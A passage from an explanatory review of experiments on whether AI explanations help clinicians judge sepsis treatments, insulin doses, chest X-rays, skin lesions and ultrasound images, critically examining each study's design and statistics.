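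Physicians who saw the AI's recommendation chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, while the recommendation itself was optimal 31.8% of the time. Most of this gap was present without the AI's advice, since physicians who received none chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time, about 15 points above the AI's rate. The 9-point gain with the recommendation was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). It also looks weaker in the originally planned analysis, which used the experts' full seven-point ratings instead of counting only optimal choices.

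### Partly following a poor recommendation

Sivaraman and colleagues think the single recommendation helped because it made physicians reconsider the case and then adapt the advice. Physicians chose the AI's treatment 8.0% of the time without seeing the recommendation and 26.8% of the time with it. This increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice, which looks like over-reliance. But when the advice was poor, the share who chose a neighbouring treatment, one step away in either fluid or vasopressor, also rose, from 25.5% to 38.8% (p = 0.09).

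One case involved a 63-year-old woman with a kidney infection and a blood pressure of 71/53. The share of physicians who chose to give fluid first and add a vasopressor only if the fluid didn't work was 24 percentage points higher when the screen showed an AI recommendation. The AI could not have recommended this plan, because its list of treatments contained no conditional plans.

In the six cases where the AI's advice was poor, treatments next to the one it recommended were far more likely to be optimal than more distant ones. This explains why partly following the advice worked, but the result depended on where the good treatments happened to lie. If a good treatment had lain in the opposite direction, moving part of the way towards the AI's recommendation would have led physicians away from that treatment. The researchers also added this analysis after collecting the data, so it is better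 evidence for a hypothesis than for a general rule.

The other formats gave physicians less to adapt. When the AI listed poor treatments as options to consider, the share of physicians choosing one of them rose from 1.8% without advice to 17.8%. When it wrongly warned against good treatments, the share choosing them fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

The experiment gave physicians very little explanation of the AI's advice. The card with the recommended treatment stated only that similar patients who received it had the lowest risk of death, and that the AI had based this on 100 patients. It listed no features, although the same team had shown physicians lists of typical and unusual features in an earlier study. In their comments, 23 participants asked for a causal explanation of the advice and 10 wanted to know which clinical features the AI used. Physicians who overcame bad advice did so without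 a causal explanation or a list of features.

### Explanations as a safeguard

In the eye-tracking paper, Nagendran and colleagues describe how an explanation is supposed to protect a patient. The doctor sees unsafe advice, reads the explanation, notices that it is deficient or doesn't justify the advice, and so rejects the advice. To test whether this happens, an experiment must show doctors advice known to be unsafe, both with and without an explanation. No experiment in the sepsis series did this.

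| Experiment | Explanation | Same advice also shown unexplained | Some advice known to be bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sivaraman and colleagues, 2023 | SHAP chart of why the patient belonged to a group | Yes | No |
| Nagendran and colleagues, 2023 | Five features closest to the group's average | Yes | No |
| Festor and colleagues, 2025, with the 2024 eye-tracking paper | Four kinds at once, identical for safe and unsafe advice | No | Yes |
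| Sivaraman and colleagues, 2026 | Statement about 100 similar patients, with no features | No | Yes |

The series therefore gives no evidence that explanations help doctors catch bad sepsis advice, but it doesn't prove that they can't. The evidence against SHAP in particular is even weaker, because only the first experiment used it, with 24 clinicians and no agreed right answers.

Research on other decisions gives more reason for pessimism. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study of antidepressant prescribing in which explanations did not keep clinicians from being misled by deliberately poor recommendations. They also cite an experiment by Shafti and others, outside medicine, in which explanations made advice more influential, apparently regardless of their quality. Festor and colleagues add that explanations did not help doctors identify biased models in medical imaging.

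The eye-tracking paper outlines a better experiment with six conditions, in which safe and unsafe advice would each come with a good explanation, a poor one or none. It would also be worth testing whether doctors should commit to a dose before they see the AI's. Every doctor in the simulated ward did this, so each had a dose in mind before seeing an extreme one from the AI. Committing first may have protected patients more than the four explanations did.

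## Insulin dosing with explanations corrected by doctors

Several doctors in the first London sepsis experiment objected that the features listed beside the AI's doses made little physiological sense. A team in Shanghai found similar faults in the explanations from its insulin dosing system, and added medical rules to the explanation software until specialists approved of the results. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and a test of it on eight clinicians.

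Many hospital patients with type 2 diabetes need insulin injections, and doctors adjust the doses from day to day. Too little insulin leaves blood glucose high, and too much can make it dangerously low. Since December 2022, doctors at Zhongshan Hospital have been able to get a recommended dose from a neural network, which uses details such as age, weight, blood tests, and the past three days' glucose readings and drugs. If they click "Expand explanation", the screen lists the ten items that supposedly contributed most to the recommendation.

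Two trials give some support for the doses, but neither tested the explanations. The network comes from an earlier project, *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, in which it learned by trial and error on a computer model of patients. In a trial on 16 real patients with no comparison group, average glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre (mmol/L). *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* reports a randomised trial of a related system in 149 adults, in which the system controlled glucose no worse than senior physicians did.

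### Contributions from pairs of features

Ordinary SHAP gives each feature a single number, which includes a share of any interaction with other features. He and colleagues wanted to show interactions separately, because the effect of a glucose reading on the right dose depends on how much insulin the patient has already received. They chose a method that Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal introduced for this purpose in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019).

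In the version for pairs, a single feature's contribution is the change in the model's output when that feature is the only one known. The contribution of a pair is whatever the two features add together beyond their separate effects:

$$\delta_{ij}(T)=v(T\cup\{i,j\})-v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup\{j\})+v(T)$$

As before, $v$ is the model's average output when only some features are known. $T$ is the group of features that come before both $i$ and $j$ in a random order, and the method averages over all orders. The contributions of all single features and pairs add up to the prediction minus the baseline.

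For the patient with high lactate and low blood pressure from the first section, lactate gets 8 points, pressure gets 4, and the pair gets 40 − 18 − 14 + 10 = 18. The additive model with the same SHAP values would give lactate 17, pressure 13 and the pair 0, so this method can distinguish two models that ordinary SHAP cannot. The drawback is the number of contributions, since 20 features form 190 pairs.

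He and colleagues say they preferred this index to an older one, the Shapley interaction index, because its contributions add up to the prediction. But their paper prints the formula for the older index. This may only be a mistake in the write-up, but it matters which index the software used. Suppose three findings each add 1 unit of insulin, and all three together add another 12. The newer index gives 1 unit to each finding and 4 to each pair, for a total of 15. The older one gives 6 to each pair, so the pairs alone total 18, more than the whole increase. For the contributions to add up to 15, each finding would then need a contribution of −1, although each one raises the dose. Dhamdhere and colleagues use a similar example to criticise the older index.

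### Medical rules in the regression

Like Kernel SHAP, the software estimates the contributions by fitting a regression to the network's outputs for altered versions of the patient's data. *Faith-Shap* (2022) explains that this works for single features because, with the right weights, the contributions that best fit the model's outputs are exactly the Shapley values.

He and colleagues added a second part to the regression:

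quantity to minimise = misfit to the network's outputs + penalties for breaking medical rules

The penalties change only the explanation. The network and its recommended dose stay the same.

To write the rules, three specialists reviewed explanations and commented on the features, the direction of their effects and the size. Engineers turned the comments into penalties, and the cycle continued until the specialists agreed that the explanations fitted medical common sense. The final rules fall into five groups:

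- a rise in glucose should not lower the dose, and a fall should not raise it
- the effects of other diabetes drugs should fit the changes in those drugs
- the explanation should favour the glucose readings most relevant to the injection
- it should not give much weight to missing records
- combinations of glucose and insulin should have the medically expected effect

*Integrating Prior Knowledge in Post-hoc Explanations* (2022) had already proposed a general formula for balancing an explanation's usual goals against the user's knowledge. Some explanations can be adapted this way and remain true. For example, if several different changes would each get a refused loan applicant accepted, the bank can honestly mention one that the applicant understands, such as a higher salary. But a feature's Shapley value is fixed once the analyst has chosen the reference group and the way to fill in unknown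 features. A penalty can bring the estimate closer to the correct value if the sample is small and noisy, but it can also push the estimate further away.

After the researchers added the rule about relevant glucose readings, the share of such readings in the explanations rose from 30.9% to 65.4% in the main dataset. The network had not changed, so it can't have started using them more. This suggests that the rule can strongly push the explanations towards those readings.

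The rule about missing records is the most worrying. A network could easily learn from gaps in the data, for example because doctors measure glucose less often in patients who are doing well. If the network recommended a dose mainly because readings were missing, the doctor would need to know, but the rule makes the explanation less likely to show this.

### From 6 units to 3

He and colleagues illustrate the rules with a patient whose insulin before lunch had fallen from 6 units to 3. The patient's glucose after lunch then rose from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. A doctor would conclude that 3 units was too little, but in the original explanation this combination of insulin and glucose contributed negatively to the next dose before lunch. With the rule in place, the contribution became positive, which He and colleagues present as correcting an error.

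The original explanation may have been wrong about the network, if the software tried too few combinations of features to estimate the contribution well. Or the explanation may have been right and the fault in the network, which might have learned, for instance, that doctors who have just cut a dose usually keep it low.

*BayLIME* (2020) suggests a way to find out. It adds prior knowledge to LIME, another method that explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to altered copies of the data. The prior knowledge dominates the result when there are few copies and matters less as their number grows. The Shanghai team could therefore have run the explanation without the rule on a much larger sample. If the contribution turned positive, the rule had corrected an estimation error, but if it stayed negative, the rule had hidden what the network did. A quicker check would be to change the last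 glucose reading from 14.8 back to 11.7 and see whether the recommended dose fell. The team's paper reports neither test.

A negative contribution from a pair can also be part of a sensible recommendation. The doses in this example are invented.

| What the network knows | Recommended dose |
|---|---|
| Neither finding | 5 units |
| Only that insulin was cut | 6 units |
| Only that glucose rose | 7 units |
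| Both | 7.5 units |

The cut in insulin contributes +1 unit and the rise in glucose +2, but the pair contributes 7.5 − 6 − 7 + 5 = −0.5. Either finding suggests that the patient needs more insulin, so the second adds less to the dose once the first is known. Dhamdhere and colleagues found the same pattern in a model of house prices, where most of the influential pairs partly cancelled the separate effects of their features, probably because the features were correlated. We know from medicine that this patient's dose should go up, but not whether the pair's contribution should be positive or negative, so a rule against negative values could make a correct explanation of a good dose wrong.

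The rule would do the most harm if the network's dose was bad. Suppose the network again recommends 3 units because it has misread the rise in glucose. The original explanation would show a negative contribution that a doctor might notice and question. Changing it to the expected positive contribution would remove that warning. The hospital could instead use the rules to flag doses for review. If an explanation broke a rule, the software would leave it unchanged and prompt the doctor to check the dose.

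### Agreement with specialists

To test the rules, three endocrinologists (specialists in hormone disorders such as diabetes) reviewed 40 cases without knowing which version of the explanation they were seeing. For each recommended dose, they chose the three features that should matter most, based on guidelines and their own experience. The explanation's top ten items included 58.6% of these features in the original version and 80.6% with the rules.

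This measures plausibility, not faithfulness, because the specialists based their choices on medical knowledge rather than on anything the network had done. Software that ignored the network and printed the three features from a textbook could score 100%. The increase is also unsurprising because specialists had helped revise the explanations until they looked right.

The endocrinologists also judged whether each item was correct, which again meant consistent with medical knowledge. The share of items with a suitable feature, direction and size rose from 52.5% to 74.3%, so they still rejected about a quarter in the final version.

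The same standard influenced the choice of method. SHAP gave great weight to past insulin injections, including some that did not match the type of insulin being predicted, and little weight to glucose for some regimens. He and colleagues took this as a sign that SHAP needed improvement, but these weights could equally be an accurate description of a network that copies recent prescriptions. They made one check on the network itself, by shuffling each input and measuring how much this mattered. Past insulin doses were influential, in line with their own explanations, but this result is for the whole cohort and can't show whether any one patient's explanation is right.

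A faithfulness test would have been more useful here, but *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that different tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. The Shanghai team would therefore have needed to name its test, and preferably to use several.

Developers can also train the model itself to produce explanations that people find plausible. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested this on models that could take a known shortcut, using SHAP and five other explanation methods. Models with more plausible explanations did not necessarily rely less on the shortcut. The Shanghai rules don't change the network, so they can't reduce its reliance on a shortcut.

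### Eight clinicians, 40 cases

The test of clinicians compared a prediction alone with the same prediction plus an explanation, which the Seattle experiment had not done. Half of the eight participants had one to three years of experience, and the rest had at least four. Each first recommended insulin doses for 40 patients without help. At least a week later, they saw the same patients with the AI's dose, and at least a week after that, with both the dose and the corrected explanation. The researchers measured error as the difference between the clinicians' doses and those set by three specialists.

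| | No AI | AI dose | AI dose and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, in units | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Average confidence, out of 10 | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

The total fall in error, from 1.14 to 0.89 units, was statistically significant and is equivalent to moving one dose in four a whole unit closer to the specialists' choice. The dose alone reduced the error by 0.13 units and the explanation reduced it by a further 0.12, but neither reduction was significant by itself. He and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the dose alone contributed little, and that explanations may in some situations be "indispensable". The figures don't support this contrast, because the two reductions were nearly equal.

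Confidence rose more clearly than accuracy. The less experienced clinicians became significantly more accurate during the test, so some of their added confidence was probably justified. The more experienced clinicians improved little, but the explanation still made them significantly more confident. He et al. suggest that this is because the rules reflect how senior doctors think. If so, the experienced clinicians may have become more confident because they saw their own reasoning in the explanation, whether or not the network had used it.

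The study's design makes it hard to attribute even the small gain in accuracy to the explanation. All participants went through the three stages in the same order, so they saw the explanation only on their third attempt at each case. The researchers didn't tell them that the cases were repeats, but participants may have remembered patients, improved with practice, or felt surer of an answer they had given before. He and colleagues acknowledge a possible "minor" effect of order, but they couldn't measure it because they had no group that judged the cases three times without help.

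The specialists' doses are a reasonable standard, but a dose closer to theirs would not always control glucose better. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Explainable Insulin Decision-making System to Assist Physicians in Diabetes Management*, which appears to be a copy of the study's registration, excludes patients with more than 40% of their insulin or glucose data missing. The test would therefore have left out the patients for whom the rule about missing records matters most.

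No clinician saw the original explanations, so the experiment can't show whether the specialists' corrections helped anyone choose a better dose.

### Shuffled explanations

He and colleagues also tested whether any explanation would have done as well. For ten cases, they randomly reassigned the contributions to different features, and experts checked that none of the shuffled explanations happened to describe a plausible but rare situation. The clinicians judged each case first without help, then with the AI's dose, and finally with both the dose and the shuffled explanation. Nobody told them the explanation was faulty.

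The benefit seen with the corrected explanations shrank, and in some cases became a loss. Less experienced clinicians were especially susceptible. In Vienna, random charts made no clear difference to how much doctors followed the advice, so the Shanghai result is better evidence that the content of an explanation matters.

However, the researchers measured benefit with a score that combines accuracy and confidence. If a clinician saw an absurd explanation, became less confident and kept the same dose, this would count against the explanation, although it is a sensible reaction. Abandoning a good dose would be more serious, and the combined score doesn't separate the two. With ten cases and eight people, the test could also produce at most 80 comparisons per stage.

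The experts had removed anything plausible from the shuffled explanations, so the test shows only how clinicians respond to explanations that look wrong. Clinicians would be much less likely to notice that a corrected explanation misdescribes the network, because it looks right.

### Matching expectations

Interviews suggest that clinicians, too, judge explanations mainly by whether they look right. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, 12 of the 15 German cardiovascular professionals ranked SHAP first among three methods, and ten said the explanation agreed with their own reasoning. The participants saw only one SHAP chart, which two senior cardiologists had already checked for clinical plausibility, so the interviews can't show how they would have reacted to a chart that contradicted their reasoning.

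Nine of them also commented favourably on what the chart showed about the prediction's accuracy, although a SHAP chart contains no such information. The paper warns that SHAP can create a false sense of understanding and reinforce what people already believe.

The participants also saw a table of changes that would lower the predicted risk of worsening heart failure. Nobody had adjusted this table to fit medical expectations. One cardiologist noticed that raising haemoglobin, the oxygen-carrying protein in blood, lowered the predicted risk more than reducing the heart-failure marker NT-proBNP did, and warned that this might lead someone to give an inappropriate transfusion. The table was a poor guide to treatment, but it exposed an oddity in the model that a rule like those in Shanghai might have hidden.

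In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed 14 intensive care doctors and nurses in Australia about explanations that disagree. They showed them alerts for two deteriorating patients. Two methods explained each alert by listing three factors each. For one patient, the first method's top factor was the vital sign that later triggered the hospital's alarm, but the second method didn't list it. For the other patient, both methods listed the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

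This did not concern the participants much, as long as the alert was accurate. Several said they would examine the patient whatever the explanation was. That is a sensible response to an alert, which only has to get a doctor to the bedside, but it would be less reassuring for an insulin dose, where the doctor has to choose a number. The researchers had also picked only correct alerts, and on a ward nobody knows in advance which alerts are correct.

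Twelve of the 14 participants linked trust to how well the system fitted their own view of the patient. One preferred an explanation because "it fits with my ground truth". Rahman and colleagues used a similar standard when they compared the explanations with the vital sign that set off the alarm. But the model might have predicted the deterioration from something else, and then the explanation that looked wrong could have been the more faithful one.

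Explanations can also change what clinicians consider important. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, 39 nurses and physicians listed the five features that best showed why a patient was at high risk, and could revise the list after each explanation. Explanations that showed each feature's contribution, calculated with a method other than SHAP, led to an average of 0.81 changes in the ranking. The study didn't test whether the revised lists led to better decisions.

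### Help for unsure and less experienced clinicians

Of these studies, *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* offers the strongest support for explanations. Wysocki and colleagues asked 23 British health professionals whether to admit or discharge ten invented patients with cancer and COVID-19. Participants saw a model's recommendation and severity score for every patient, and for the last five they also saw a SHAP chart and a plot comparing the patient with past patients.

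After seeing the explanations, 52% of participants rated the tool more helpful in cases where they were unsure what to do, and 22% rated it less helpful. The overall change narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). Three of those who found it more helpful had rated their knowledge of such patients at 2 out of 7. Wysocki and colleagues suggest that explanations can teach clinicians which findings matter in an unfamiliar disease. This is plausible, but less expert participants also found the tool more helpful even when it gave no explanation, so part of the benefit came from the recommendation.

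The explanations may also have made people more careful. In each half of the test, the model wrongly recommended sending one patient home because it accounted only for the severity of COVID-19, not for complications of cancer treatment. Of the 23 participants, 15 followed the wrong advice when it came without an explanation, and 11 did when it came with one. But the two halves used different patients, which could easily explain a difference of four people.

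Participants who disagreed with the model took a median of 84 seconds per case with an explanation and 61 without. The difference was not statistically significant, but it would be consistent with more careful thought. Those who agreed with the model took 38 seconds with an explanation and 48 without, a significant difference. Practice may have made them faster, since the explained cases always came second. Wysocki and colleagues also see a risk of confirmation bias, because clinicians may stop looking for other evidence too soon when an explanation supports their first impression.

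The less experienced clinicians in Shanghai had the most to gain from the corrected explanations and were the most easily misled by the shuffled ones. A corrected explanation could teach them how specialists choose insulin doses, even if it misdescribes the network. The screen should then present it as the specialists' reasoning, so that junior doctors don't take it as evidence that the network works the same way.

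## Chest X-rays and skin lesions: explanations of wrong predictions

Researchers have also tested explanations on people judging medical images. These experiments used heat maps, similar images or written reasons instead of SHAP. But they all included some wrong predictions, so unlike most of the SHAP studies, they can help show whether an explanation of a single case makes people notice a mistake.

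### A model that read age as pneumonia

In a study published in *JAMA* in December 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this with models they had deliberately made biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged what had caused patients' acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly stop working properly. For each patient, they rated the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease from the symptoms, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray.

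The clinicians judged two patients without AI and then six with it, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023). Three of the six predictions came from biased models. The Hospitalist reports that 226 randomly chosen clinicians saw explanations with the predictions, while the other 231 saw only the predictions.

The explanation was a heat map, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced the model. The researchers trained one biased model to predict age and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia, so it gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, and in one published example the colour lies over bones outside the lungs. Pneumonia is a lung infection, so this should have been a clear warning.

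Without AI, clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table shows how far their accuracy moved from there, in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | about −9 |

Each patient required three judgements, so a fall of 11.3 points is roughly one extra mistake for every three patients. The fall with biased predictions was about four times as large as the gain with standard predictions.

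The heat maps recovered 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost. Healthcare Dive reports that this gain was not statistically significant. The true benefit could be somewhat larger or zero. Even if 2.3 is right, clinicians who saw the heat maps still lost 9 of the 11.3 points, or about four-fifths.

Jabbour's explanation is that a clinician "has to understand what the explanation is communicating". Clinicians who see a coloured collarbone on a heat map may not realise that the model is using age. They might conclude that heat maps are imprecise and go on trusting the prediction. In Shanghai, specialists changed explanations that looked medically wrong. The Michigan team left such explanations in place, and clinicians got little from them, so showing a model's odd behaviour faithfully isn't enough to make people act on it.

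### Boxes and typical X-rays

A heat map is a local explanation, meaning it explains a single prediction. In 2022, a team led from Johns Hopkins University compared another local explanation, a box around the suspicious part of a chest X-ray, with a typical X-ray of the diagnosis the AI had suggested. The team called the typical X-ray a global explanation because it illustrates how the AI reaches diagnoses in general.

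The participants were 220 US physicians, of whom 132 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. Each read eight X-rays with advice from a fictitious AI, which was right for six and wrong for two. Radiologists had prepared the advice and explanations to imitate a good system.

| AI advice | Physicians' accuracy with box | Physicians' accuracy with typical X-ray |
|---|---|---|
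| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Incorrect | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Physicians did significantly better with boxes when the advice was correct. They did slightly worse with boxes when it was incorrect. This second difference was not significant, but each physician saw only two cases with incorrect advice, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

Some physicians saw an X-ray with correct AI advice and others saw the same X-ray with incorrect advice, so comparing their diagnoses shows how the advice influenced them. One X-ray showed a dislocated joint at the collarbone. All 75 physicians who saw the correct diagnosis, with a box marking the dislocation, diagnosed it correctly. Only three of 23 did so when the AI diagnosed a pleural plaque, a thickening of the lining around the lung, and drew a box around the supposed plaque.

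The researchers also reported that physicians placed more "simple trust" in boxes, whether the advice was right or wrong. They measured simple trust as how closely a physician's diagnosis matched the advice, divided by the time spent considering it. Physicians spent about 20 seconds on incorrect advice with a box and 24 seconds with a typical X-ray. Boxes would therefore score higher on trust if they were quicker to read, even if physicians followed the advice no more often. Accuracy on wrong advice was nearly the same for both explanations, so the higher trust scores may mostly reflect faster reading.

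Physicians' ratings of how useful the advice was and how confident they felt did not differ significantly between the two explanations. A hospital that chose between them by these ratings would have missed the 7.5-point difference in accuracy when the advice was correct. The experiment can't show whether either explanation was better than none, because every physician saw one or the other.

### Lay people judging moles

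*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) did include people who saw a prediction without an explanation. The preprint describes two experiments, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. In one, 623 people with no medical background each classified 12 photographs of skin lesions as harmless moles or melanoma, a dangerous cancer. The AI classified ten of the 12 correctly.

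One group saw only the AI's prediction and its stated confidence. The others also saw a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or written reasons. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| What people saw | AI correct | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
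| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Every explanation made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. The difference between right and wrong predictions was highly significant. People's accuracy depended significantly more on whether the AI was right when they saw written reasons than when they saw only the prediction (p = 0.035). Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups, so the ranking in the last column could be due to chance.

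That column also depends heavily on how often the AI was wrong. Compared with the bare prediction, written reasons added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate system, written reasons would beat the bare prediction overall whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. Here it was right 83% of the time, so written reasons looked like the best explanation even though they protected people least from mistakes.

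Most of the 6.1-point overall gain in accuracy came from harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11.1 points. Since half the images were melanomas, accuracy on melanomas, where a mistake matters most, rose by only about one point.

One model made the diagnosis, and GPT-4V, a language model that can read images, wrote the reasons for it. The researchers gave GPT-4V the image and the diagnosis, right or wrong, and asked it to explain the diagnosis. Its explanations therefore supported the diagnosis without showing how the first model had reached it. For one harmless mole labelled as melanoma, the written reason was that the two halves did not match. Participants had just learned in a tutorial that this is a recognised warning sign of melanoma, and they had no easy way to tell that it was being misapplied.

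### Primary care physicians and a low starting point

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had a harder task. They saw 12 photographs of skin conditions and typed in up to three possible diagnoses for each. The AI's expected accuracy was 79%.

Working alone, the physicians ranked the correct diagnosis first 11.5% of the time. AI help raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The prediction alone helped most (+25.8) and written reasons helped least (+17.7), but the difference was not significant (p = 0.268). Among lay people, the order was reversed.

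When the AI was wrong, no explanation changed the physicians' accuracy significantly; the changes ranged from zero to about 2 points. Xu and colleagues call the physicians resilient. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, goes further and reports that clinicians "caught AI errors".

The results don't establish this. Accuracy that starts at 11.5% can't fall by more than 11.5 points. More importantly, a physician who switched from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's different wrong diagnosis would be no less accurate. Lay people had only two answers to choose from, so switching to the AI's wrong answer always meant giving up the right one, which lowered their accuracy. Much of the AI's influence on physicians could have left their accuracy unchanged.

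The physicians also ignored a lot of good advice. Their accuracy with AI was about 33%, less than half the AI's own. Their top-three accuracy rose much more, from 16.1% to about 60%, which suggests that many added the AI's diagnosis to their list without putting it first. Being equally cautious about good and bad advice might be sensible, but it doesn't show that they could tell the two apart.

A comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task provides better evidence that expertise matters. Students were more likely than physicians to be classed as "deferential", meaning that they got answers right only when the AI was right. The difference was about 7 percentage points (p = 0.037), which suggests that training reduces deference but falls far short of eliminating it.

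Physicians' confidence, however, matched their accuracy better with written reasons (a correlation of 0.49) than without AI (0.08), even when the AI was wrong. This is an advantage because a doctor who is unsure of a wrong diagnosis is more likely to order a test or refer the patient. For lay people, written reasons made confidence a worse guide to accuracy when the AI was wrong.

*From algorithm performance to clinical value in AI-assisted skin cancer diagnostics* describes an experiment in which explanations made clinicians more confident than ordinary AI support did, but no more accurate.

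### Deciding before or after seeing the AI

In both experiments, Xu and colleagues randomly assigned half of the conditions to show the AI's output from the start. In the other half, people gave their own answer before seeing the output. Those who saw the output first then reconsidered each image with the output hidden, so that everyone made the same number of decisions.

Whether participants decided first or saw the AI first made no significant difference to final accuracy, either for lay people (p = 0.650) or for physicians (p = 0.572). The case for deciding first therefore depends on whether it reduces deference. Among lay people, seeing the AI first raised the share of deferential participants by an average of 8.4 percentage points, which was not significant. Among physicians, the largest rise was 19 points, in the group with written reasons. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed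 Patient*, lead author Orson Xu describes this as particularly strong deference.

The measure is weak evidence for that conclusion. Each person saw only two or three wrong predictions, and anyone who got all of those images wrong counted as deferential. A physician who ignored the AI on two such images, and had the usual 11.5% chance of diagnosing each correctly, would get both wrong 78% of the time and could still be labelled deferential.

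Other research favours the opposite order. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites work on diagnostic software in which suggestions helped more when doctors saw them before forming their own hypotheses. Early suggestions can bring up a disease the doctor would not have considered, but they can also fix the doctor's attention on the wrong one. The better order may therefore depend on whether doctors more often miss possibilities or accept bad suggestions.

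### Radiologists with step-by-step reasons

Spitzer and colleagues provide the best evidence in favour of explanations. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* quiz, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan. The radiologists typed a diagnosis. One group worked alone, and the others had one of three kinds of help from the language model GPT-4:

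- a diagnosis with little or no explanation
- a list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification
- a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning

Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. They were also 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the diagnosis with little or no explanation (p = 0.040). The researchers conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the AI's mistakes.

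Their figures for wrong diagnoses don't support that. When the AI's diagnosis and any explanation were both wrong, radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning adopted the diagnosis 30.4% of the time, compared with 30.6% for those who saw the standard answer. When the AI was right, they adopted its diagnosis 91 to 94% of the time with the reasoning and 81 to 90% with the standard answer. The reasoning seems to have made no difference to how often radiologists accepted wrong diagnoses, though it may have persuaded them to accept more correct ones.

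Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also improved the advice itself, raising its accuracy from 75% to 80%, or one more correct case out of 20. That could account for several of the 7.2 points even if the radiologists read none of the reasoning.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. In a statistical model that adjusted for whether the AI's diagnoses and explanations were correct, the step-by-step group still did significantly better (p = 0.016). But when they compared only cases where all versions of the AI were equally right or wrong, accuracy was 94.0% with the reasoning and 89.6% with the standard answer, and the reasoning had no significant effect. They point out that this comparison drops the cases where AI help made the most difference. It still better isolates the effect of the explanation, so the benefit is plausible but unproven.

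More worryingly, radiologists shown the list of five diagnoses adopted its top diagnosis 63 to 80% of the time when it was wrong. Doctors routinely draw up such lists to avoid settling on one idea too soon, but Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options may seem complete and discourage the search for a sixth. However, the list was wrong about different cases from the other versions, and its mistakes may simply have been harder to spot.

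### Ten clinicians and ten responses

Averages can also hide people who do worse with an explanation. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked nine sonographers and a trainee obstetrician to estimate how far along a pregnancy was from ultrasound images of the fetal head. Sonographers normally measure the head and look up the result on a growth chart, but here the participants had to judge by eye, which none of them had trained to do.

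They first made estimates from 65 images without help. At least a day later, they repeated the task with the AI's estimate, and after at least another day, they repeated it with both the estimate and an explanation. The explanation showed parts of earlier images that the model considered similar, with heat maps. These comparisons were part of the model's own calculation, unlike GPT-4V's reasons for another model's diagnosis.

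The average error fell significantly with the AI's estimate, from 23.5 days to 15.7. It was 14.3 days when clinicians also saw the explanation, but that further drop could easily be due to chance (p = 0.6). Six clinicians improved with the explanation and four got worse.

| Change in error with explanation | Agreement with the model, without and with explanation | Clinician's comment, paraphrased |
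|---|---|---|
| 7.1 days better | 49%, then 98% | Seeing where the model looked increased trust |
| 7.1 days better | 29%, then 37% | Showed where to look, but was sometimes far off |
| 1.1 days better | 100% both times | Helped with estimating |
| 0.4 days worse | 100% both times | Proof of accuracy would be explanation enough |
| 4.4 days worse | 97%, then 69% | Lost interest in what the algorithm thought |

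The model's average error was 9.4 days, far lower than the clinicians' error when they worked alone, so following it was usually the best choice. The first clinician in the table became more accurate by agreeing with it nearly always, and the last became less accurate by relying on it less. Neither necessarily got better or worse at recognising the model's mistakes. With a poor model, the same two reactions might have had the opposite effects.

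Nicolson and colleagues also counted how often clinicians moved towards the model's estimate when it was less accurate than their own first estimate, and how often they failed to move when it was more accurate. With explanations, clinicians failed to follow a better estimate more than twice as often as they followed a worse one. The share of appropriate responses rose from 65.8% to 69.2%, but the increase was not significant.

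Clinicians who called the explanations helpful tended to be those whose estimates improved (a correlation of 0.74), whereas usefulness ratings in the London sepsis experiment did not predict prescribing. But clinicians gave the helpfulness ratings afterwards, and nothing known beforehand, including age, experience and attitudes to AI, predicted who would benefit. A hospital therefore couldn't use the result to decide who should see explanations. With ten participants, the study could also have missed a real predictor.

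Participants' confidence rose slightly but significantly when they saw the explanations. Their trust in the algorithm did not rise, and if anything, their distrust increased. One participant complained that the highlighted areas were often unrelated to the test image. Participants always saw the explanations last, so some of the added confidence may have come from practice.

### Expertise, checking and error rates

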